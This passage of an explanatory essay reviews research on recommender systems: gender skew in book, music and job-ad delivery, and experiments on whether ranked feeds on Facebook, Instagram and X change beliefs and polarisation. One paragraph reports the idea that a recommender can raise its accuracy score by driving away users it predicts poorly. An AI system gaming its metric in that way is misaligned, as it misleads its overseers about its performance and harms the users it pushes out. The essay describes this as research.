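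The gender data have serious gaps. More than half of the Goodreads books had no listed author in the records the researchers used, and the library data classified authors only as male, female or unknown. Ekstrand and Kluver decline to say what share of female authors would be right. Every Goodreads list had a higher share of women than the Library of Congress, but none had more women than men.

### A quarter of the artists, further down the list

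Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, began by interviewing nine musicians, seven of them men, about what would make recommendations fair. The musicians mostly opposed steering listeners towards particular genres, but all thought platforms should promote women. Several suggested aiming for half women, and some wanted the change to be gradual so that listeners would not resent it.

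The researchers then tested a common form of matrix factorisation on the listening records of about 112,000 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.44% of the solo artists it recommended and 25.26% of those in people's listening histories, so it reproduced the existing imbalance almost exactly. But it tended to place women lower in its lists, with an average of 6.8 artists before the first woman and 0.6 before the first man. Some of this gap is unavoidable when women are a minority, but random lists with a similar share of women had an average of 3.3 artists before the first woman.

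Ferraro and colleagues conclude that women get less exposure, but differences between listeners may explain part of the gap. If half of all listeners got lists that were 40% women and half got lists that were 10% women, both in random order, the first group would see an average of 1.5 men before the first woman and the second group would see nine. The overall average would be 5.25, even though 25% of the recommended artists would be women. The researchers' results for songs suggest that lists did vary in this way. Men had 71% of the recommended songs, yet an average of 4.7 songs came before the first one by a man. If every list had been 71% men in random order, that average would have been about 0.4.

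Ferraro and colleagues tried to improve women's positions by moving every man down the list by a fixed number of places. They simulated 20 rounds in which users listened to all ten recommendations and the software learned from the result. Users listened to more women, and the recommender eventually learned from this change. The increase in listening follows from the assumption that users listen to everything recommended to them. The change in the recommender is more informative, because it suggests that a feedback loop can also carry a correction forward.

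*It's Not You, It's Me*, a follow-up by Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, varied how the simulated users chose. Over time, fairness depended more on the reordering method than on how users chose. The assumption that users accept every recommendation is therefore less worrying, but real listeners might still skip artists they don't like.

### What the British government found about streaming

Last.fm data can't show what Spotify or Apple Music does. For *The impact of recommendation algorithms on the UK's music industry* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, drew on interviews, surveys and existing research. It called the evidence on unfair bias "mixed, and at times inconclusive". Among the creators who answered its survey, 68% were concerned that algorithms could favour some demographic groups, and 89% that they could favour some artists or labels.

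Hesmondhalgh, Campos Valverde and colleagues (2023) reviewed the academic literature for the centre in *The impact of algorithmically driven recommendation systems on music consumption and production*. They found plenty of research on popularity bias, much less consistent research on gender, and very little on race, class or sexuality. Some studies found that platforms mostly recommended white male artists, while others suggested that recommenders might increase listening to female artists. UK streaming had shifted slightly towards less popular artists since 2018, but nobody had established whether recommendations caused the shift.

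Figures from some streaming services suggested that listeners seek out about 70% of what they play and that the services guide them to the other 30%. This limits how much recommendations can directly affect the income of any group of creators. But a listener who searches for a song may have first heard it through a recommendation, so the 30% probably understates the influence of recommendations.

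The centre also noted that whether a recommender is "unfair" depends on what it is compared with. The comparison could be with the music industry as it was, when charts and radio strongly favoured a few artists, or with an industry rebuilt to be as fair as possible. A service that gave women slightly more exposure than radio used to would seem fair by the first standard but could easily seem unfair by the second.

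### Who sees the lumberjack job

A platform's choices matter more when it decides who sees adverts for jobs and homes. For *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts to test whether Facebook's software would skew who saw them. They advertised 11 kinds of job, using five pictures for each, and ran all the adverts at the same time with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Facebook reported the sex of the people it reached, and the researchers estimated their race from public voter records.

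The most extreme results were these:

| Advert | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |

Some of the housing adverts reached an audience that was 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black. Because the adverts in each test competed for the same people at the same time, differences in other advertisers' bids can't explain these results. Facebook's software must have responded to the adverts themselves.

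Facebook's software did not need users to show any interest before it responded to an ad's picture. In another test, the researchers used pictures that they expected to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the target audience was all US users, the audience reached was still 58% men for the "male" pictures and 44% men for the "female" ones. Users could not have preferred one white square to another, so the software had apparently classified the hidden images automatically and predicted who would respond.

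An advertising auction can turn a small predicted difference into a large gap in exposure. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click on a job advert, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Showing the advert is worth 3 cents for a man and 2 cents for a woman. If a rival advert is worth 2.5 cents for everyone, the job advert wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. If the platform had shown the job advert to equal numbers of men and women, women would have supplied 40% of the clicks. Facebook's real auctions are more complicated, but they also combine bids with predicted relevance.

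An advert's budget alone can also skew its audience. When the researchers varied only the budget, the audience for identical adverts was more than 55% men on very low budgets and less than 45% men on high ones. This fits the explanation that advertisers compete harder to reach women, so an employer with little money tends to reach men.

Ali and colleagues distinguish skew from discrimination. They do not object to Facebook showing an advert for country music mostly to white users, but US law prohibits discrimination in marketing jobs, housing and credit. They tested only their own adverts, so their results can't establish how Facebook delivers job, housing and credit adverts in general. The results do show that a ban on targeting by sex or race would not be enough to prevent skewed delivery. Facebook had agreed to restrict such targeting for job, housing and credit adverts, which would give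 its delivery software larger audiences to choose from and so more influence over who sees them.

### Changing gender on LinkedIn

In late 2025, some women on LinkedIn changed their profile gender to male and reported that their posts then reached more people. They suspected that the site's ranking put women at a disadvantage. LinkedIn denied using gender to decide how widely to show a post.

Such tests are weak evidence, mainly because reach varies a great deal from post to post. Suppose 200 women try the change and it has no effect, but one in ten happens to have a post that reaches twice as many people as her last one. Those 20 women have more reason to write about their results than the other 180. People are also more likely to try the experiment after a bad month, when their reach would probably have recovered anyway. Anyone who also changes their name or writing style, or posts about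 the experiment, has changed more than one thing.

The denial doesn't settle the matter either, because software can pick up on a characteristic without having a field for it, as the complaints about Netflix's pictures of Black characters illustrated. If LinkedIn's members responded less to women's posts, a ranking that predicts engagement would show those posts to fewer people. Changing the gender on a profile might not change that, so a test that found no effect wouldn't rule out bias.

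A better test would resemble the advert experiments. Several hundred people would agree in advance to take part, and a coin toss each week would decide which gender each profile displayed. Participants would keep everything else the same, and the organisers would count every result, including unremarkable ones. To learn whether women's posts are at a disadvantage for reasons other than the profile setting, researchers would need LinkedIn's records of which posts it considered and what it predicted for each.

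### Is it unfair to reproduce an unequal taste?

Suppose a man has read 80 books by men and 20 by women, and a recommender offers him books in the same proportions, a rule called calibration. One view is that this is fair, because he chose those books and uses the service to find others he will enjoy. Ekstrand and Kluver note that recommending irrelevant books because of who wrote them makes for poor recommendations. Calibration also helps women authors when a reader prefers them. Someone who mostly reads women, at 80% of their books, would get 80% women, whereas a rule of equal numbers would cut that share to 50%. Publishers and critics may well treat women unfairly, but on this view a reader's recommendations shouldn't be used to compensate for it.

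The other answer is that creators also have a stake in the list. If a music service reproduces listeners' habits exactly, women will stay at about a quarter of recommendations for as long as those habits last, and the recommendations may help to preserve them. Those habits also developed in an industry that gave women less airtime. The service has no neutral option, since any list favours someone. As one of the musicians told Ferraro and colleagues, "It is impossible to be impartial". The small loss of accuracy in the book experiment supports this answer, because it suggests that platforms could give women more exposure without spoiling the service for readers.

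Reproducing tastes is easiest to justify when they belong to the person who gets the recommendations. If a woman has ignored forty adverts for lumber jobs, that is some evidence of what she wants. But Facebook's software steered the lumber adverts away from women in general, including those who had never had the chance to respond to one, so women who would have liked the jobs were less likely to see them because of other people's choices.

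## Whether recommendations change what people believe, want and post

A user's genuine tastes may have come partly from the service itself. If so, a feed that matches those tastes partly matches the effects of earlier recommendations, so the match is weak evidence that the recommender only reflects what people want.

A recommender can also match its users better because some of them leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that software can improve its scores by driving away the people it predicts badly. Suppose a recommender's predictions are right 90% of the time for 80 users and 50% for another 20, or 82% overall. If those 20 leave, its accuracy rises to 90%, even though its predictions for the other 80 haven't improved.

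To find out whether recommendations change people, researchers have to give similar people different recommendations and then measure something other than their clicks. They have done this with star ratings, prices, political opinions and factual beliefs.

### An extra star

Some services show users a prediction of how much they will like an item. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on how such predictions affect people's own ratings. Participants saw a predicted rating that the researchers had raised, lowered or invented, then watched or read the item, such as a TV show or a joke, and rated it themselves.

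On a five-star scale, seeing a predicted rating one star higher led people to give ratings about 0.35 stars higher. The effect appeared with films, TV shows, songs and jokes. It occurred both when people recalled a film from long ago and when they rated something they had just finished, so poor memory alone does not explain it.

Predicted ratings also affected what people would pay. In one set of experiments, participants named their own price for songs, between 0 and 99 cents. An extra star in the predicted rating raised the price they offered by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

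Adomavicius and colleagues call this effect of predictions on ratings "preference pollution", because engineers test predictions against ratings as if the ratings were the truth. Suppose a woman would give a show 3 stars if she saw no prediction, but she sees a prediction of 4 and gives it about 3.35. The prediction was wrong by a whole star, but the recorded error is 0.65.

With an effect of this size, a single error would soon fade if the software used her latest rating as its next prediction for a similar show. The mistake would shrink from 1 star to 0.35 and then to about 0.12. But if a shop had a constant bias, always displaying one star more than its data implied, its customers' ratings would settle about 0.54 stars too high, assuming the effect stayed the same size.

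The effect seems to depend on showing predicted ratings, which most feeds don't do. When participants saw a list of recommended items without numbers, their later ratings showed no discernible bias. Average ratings from other users had about as much influence as personal predictions, so a visible count of likes might have some too, but that is a guess. Little research has examined whether the changes last beyond the session. The experiments are good evidence that a displayed prediction can alter a reported preference, but much weaker evidence that TikTok or X alters lasting tastes just by choosing what to show.

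### Turning ranking off

Political attitudes are harder to change than opinions about jokes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 US election campaign. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

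People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that on Facebook, posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, and posts from the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. Uncivil content dropped by almost half, while the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds.

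The researchers had expected a chronological feed to reduce affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other party. They found no significant change in affective polarisation, views on political issues or political knowledge. The experiment was large enough to detect an average effect on affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations, so a large effect within those three months is very unlikely.

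Meta's experiment with chronological feeds doesn't show what ranking does over ten years, or to a whole country. The researchers suggested that three months might be too short, and noted that people with chronological feeds still saw posts by friends whose own feeds were ranked. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* adds that answers to surveys about stable attitudes generally don't change in response to short-term changes in a product. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticises readings of the Meta experiments that rule out effects on society.

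Meta's part in the research has also drawn criticism. Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by one of the centres involved, Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

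### Sixty-three emergency measures

A more specific objection concerns the ranked feed used as the comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's feed around the election and that Guess and colleagues did not report them. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, the changes were meant to slow the spread of viral content and increase moderation of inflammatory posts. The exact timing and effect of most of them are still not public.

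Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used other data from Meta and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They argue that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

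If the measures lowered the share of untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24%, ordinary ranking would have reduced that content by about 22%, not 41%. For example, if 10% of a chronological feed was untrustworthy, the figure for the ranked feed would be 5.9% with the measures and about 7.8% without them. This rough calculation is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods they studied only partly overlapped.

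*Science*, which had published the experiment, did not correct it. According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, a repost of a newspaper report, an editor said the reason for raising the matter anyway was that another election was approaching and the journal was concerned about how people would cite the experiment. Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing at the time.

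The criticism weakens the claim that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation, but it weakens the finding about attitudes less. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) describes another experiment from the same election, which cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% and had no measurable effect on numerous outcomes. The emergency measures made a smaller difference, so they probably didn't hide a big effect on the average user. However, a few people saw most of the untrustworthy content, and an average over all users could miss a change in them.

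### Turning ranking on

Guess and colleagues could test only the effect of losing a ranked feed, but Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of gaining one. Of the 4,965 X users who completed their experiment in 2023, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed, which was the default, and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds for seven weeks, then compared those who had to switch with those who had started on the same feed and stayed there.

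| Change in percentage points | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. If opinions follow a bell curve, that would take someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Plausible values run from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect could be small or nearly twice the estimate.

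Switching ranking off moved the same index by only 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. That estimate comes from about three times as many people, so a reversal as large as the original shift would have been easy to see.

Neither switch changed partisanship or affective polarisation (dislike of the other party). Seven weeks of ranking did change people's views on particular questions. This seems to have happened mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

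### Following the activists

The researchers used a browser extension to compare what X would show the same people in each feed.

| Share of posts | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking raised the conservative share of posts by 2.5 percentage points, but liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one. That increase seems rather small to have changed anyone's opinions by itself. News organisations lost far more space than conservatives gained. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán suggests that more radical voices fill the space news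 organisations lost.

Gauthier and colleagues put more weight on whom people followed. They collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. People who had ranking switched on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal accounts. The researchers then calculated what a chronological feed would have shown these people by the end of the experiment. Conservative accounts would have supplied 60% more of the posts than they did for people who had never left the chronological feed (roughly 24% instead of 15%).

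This could explain why turning ranking off had no effect. Suppose a man finds three conservative activists through the ranked feed and follows them. If he later switches to a chronological feed, X stops recommending new activists to him, but he still sees posts by those three. Ranking would also have shaped the list of followed accounts that many audits use as their baseline.

The same mechanism would reconcile the X experiment with the one on Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues took people off ranked feeds and found no effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found none when they did the same on X. People who leave a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, which might be why an earlier experiment, in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018, did reduce a measure of political polarisation.

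People chose to follow the activists, so ranking may well have helped conservatives find accounts they already had a taste for. Existing taste is a less convincing explanation for the opinions, because people randomly given the ranked feed ended up with different views on Ukraine from people who weren't.

### People who had opted out

Even with random assignment, the comparison between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off is weakened because participants had chosen their initial feeds before the experiment began. Those on the chronological feed had actively chosen to leave the default. They were slightly older than those on the algorithmic feed, more likely to have a degree (63% compared with 56%) and more likely to use X for hard news (73% compared with 68%).

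Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to resemble each other in these respects, and the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, someone who dislikes having software choose for them might pick a chronological feed and also react differently when they have to give it up.

Since ranking was the default, many of the people on the chronological feed had presumably used the ranked one before. If its effects last, some of them should already have been following the accounts it promotes. If they weren't, X's ranking may have changed after Elon Musk bought the company, or they may have left the ranked feed early because they disliked it. An experiment on people who had just joined X would avoid this problem and come closer to measuring how ranking affects people who have never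 used it.

The researchers assigned people at random, so none of this undermines the effect of switching ranking on for those who experienced it. It does mean nobody knows whether the other three quarters of users once reacted the same way. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the ranking promoted whatever was most engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative content, and that it could favour other politics in other countries.

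### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching from a ranked to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, the switch reduced incivility but increased political and untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. In their experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, a browser extension re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 campaign, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The extension moved those posts down for some people and up for others.

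After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt colder. The change was about 2 degrees on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested a wider set of changes over a longer period. They gave 9,386 people an extension that worked on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the same election. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and everyone else got one of five alternatives:

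- one that promoted posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- one that did the same and also pushed down insults and moral outrage
- one that replaced political posts with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties
- one that replaced them with posts a language model expected both Democrats and Republicans to value
- one that added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

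Averaged over all five versions, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other side and slightly cooler towards their own. Only the version that pushed down outrage and the version that added news had significant effects individually.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5 degrees with the long-term rise in polarisation in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect equals about two and a half years of that rise. This sounds much more impressive than 0.027 standard deviations, which is the same result. The evidence is also not very strong. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, the overall effect only just met the usual standard of significance, and the researchers found no change in empathy between the parties or in support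 for partisan violence. But the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction.

The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same changes might have a larger effect if a platform adopted them. The changes also made participants' reported experiences on social media slightly worse. Participants spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X.

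An effect of this size would have been slightly too small for Guess and colleagues' experiment to detect reliably, so their finding of "no detectable effect" on Facebook conflicts less with the finding of "less polarisation" here than it seems to.

These experiments show that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents. But they compared the platforms' ranking with an alternative designed to be better, so they don't establish that existing rankings made people more hostile in the first place. A chronological feed might have had the same effect as the platforms' ranking, or a worse one.

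### Short lessons in a laboratory

Experiments on imitation platforms give researchers more control but are usually shorter. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments of this kind with YouTube recommendations, and its title gives the main result. That result fits the null results from Facebook, but a brief session can't reproduce years of viewing. Stray and colleagues warn that studies on simulated platforms may not generalise to real ones.

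People may be easier to influence on subjects where they have no opinion to defend. *How personalized algorithms lead to a distorted view of reality* (Ohio State University, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants learned about a subject they knew nothing about. When an algorithm controlled what they saw, they tended to explore only a limited part of the available information. Because participants had no earlier views for the algorithm to reflect, the experiment avoids a difficulty in most studies of real feeds, which is separating the algorithm's influence from users' existing views. It doesn't show how much the result applies to politics or music, where people already have many views.

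The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* describes a miniature social media platform that Jason Burton, Stefan Herzog and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen built to test how ranking affects beliefs. Nearly 500 people first responded to short arguments on political and social topics, which showed the researchers what different groups found engaging. About 1,000 others then stated their beliefs, read a feed drawn from the same posts, and stated their beliefs again. The feeds differed only in how the researchers selected and ordered the posts.

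Readers often found the most engaging posts interesting, well made and insightful, but the same posts were more likely to leave them with polarised and inaccurate beliefs. Ranking posts by readers' stated opinions of them instead of by clicks, as some have proposed, would not have solved this problem, because readers often approved of the posts that misled them.

The researchers also tried promoting posts that appealed to different groups, and posts likely to make beliefs more accurate. Both partly worked, but the results varied widely by topic. The study covered one short session with a very simple recommender, so it is better evidence that ranking can affect beliefs than of how large the effect is on a real platform.

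Users may not notice such effects. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which people made judgements after interacting with accurate or biased algorithms. The biased algorithm increased participants' bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. These algorithms were not recommenders, but the result is a reason for caution when users say that a feed has not changed their minds.

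### What people learn to post

All these experiments compare readers, but people who write posts respond to ranking too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn what will spread from the messages that ranking rewards, and that over time this changes what everyone can read. Ranking could therefore have a serious effect on public debate even if its effects on individual readers are small or mixed.

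An experiment on readers could miss how a ranked feed changes what writers post. Suppose a group of writers produces ten calm posts and ten angry ones a week, and the feed shows each angry post three times as often as each calm one. The writers notice what gets attention and later produce five calm posts and fifteen angry ones a week.

| Angry share of what readers see | Before writers adapt | After writers adapt |
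|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 50% | 75% |
| Ranked feed | 75% | 90% |
| Difference | 25 points | 15 points |

Both feeds are angrier than before, but the difference between them is smaller. A researcher who randomly assigned readers to the two feeds after the change would therefore measure a smaller effect of ranking, even though its total effect had grown.

There is some evidence that writers adapt to rankings, such as warnings from Facebook's staff that parties and publishers were writing increasingly outrageous posts. Stray and colleagues expect that politicians and journalists would also write more constructively if widely used rankings rewarded it. Their experiment could not test this, because its 9,386 readers, spread over three platforms, were far too few to change writers' incentives.

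Clementson's article is a commentary, and one of the more direct tests of its idea found evidence against it. Lischka and Garz found that Twitter's ranking did not increase clickbait, meaning headlines that withhold or exaggerate something to win clicks. A ranking can encourage a style only if it rewards that style, and the formula Twitter published in 2023 gave far more weight to replies than to likes. If earlier versions did something similar, an infuriating headline may have gained more from ranking than a teasing one. News organisations also had reasons to write clickbait before any feed was ranked, since many of them earn money from each visit to their sites. The finding is evidence against the broad claim that ranking makes every attention-seeking technique more common, but it does not settle whether Twitter's ranking made posts angrier.
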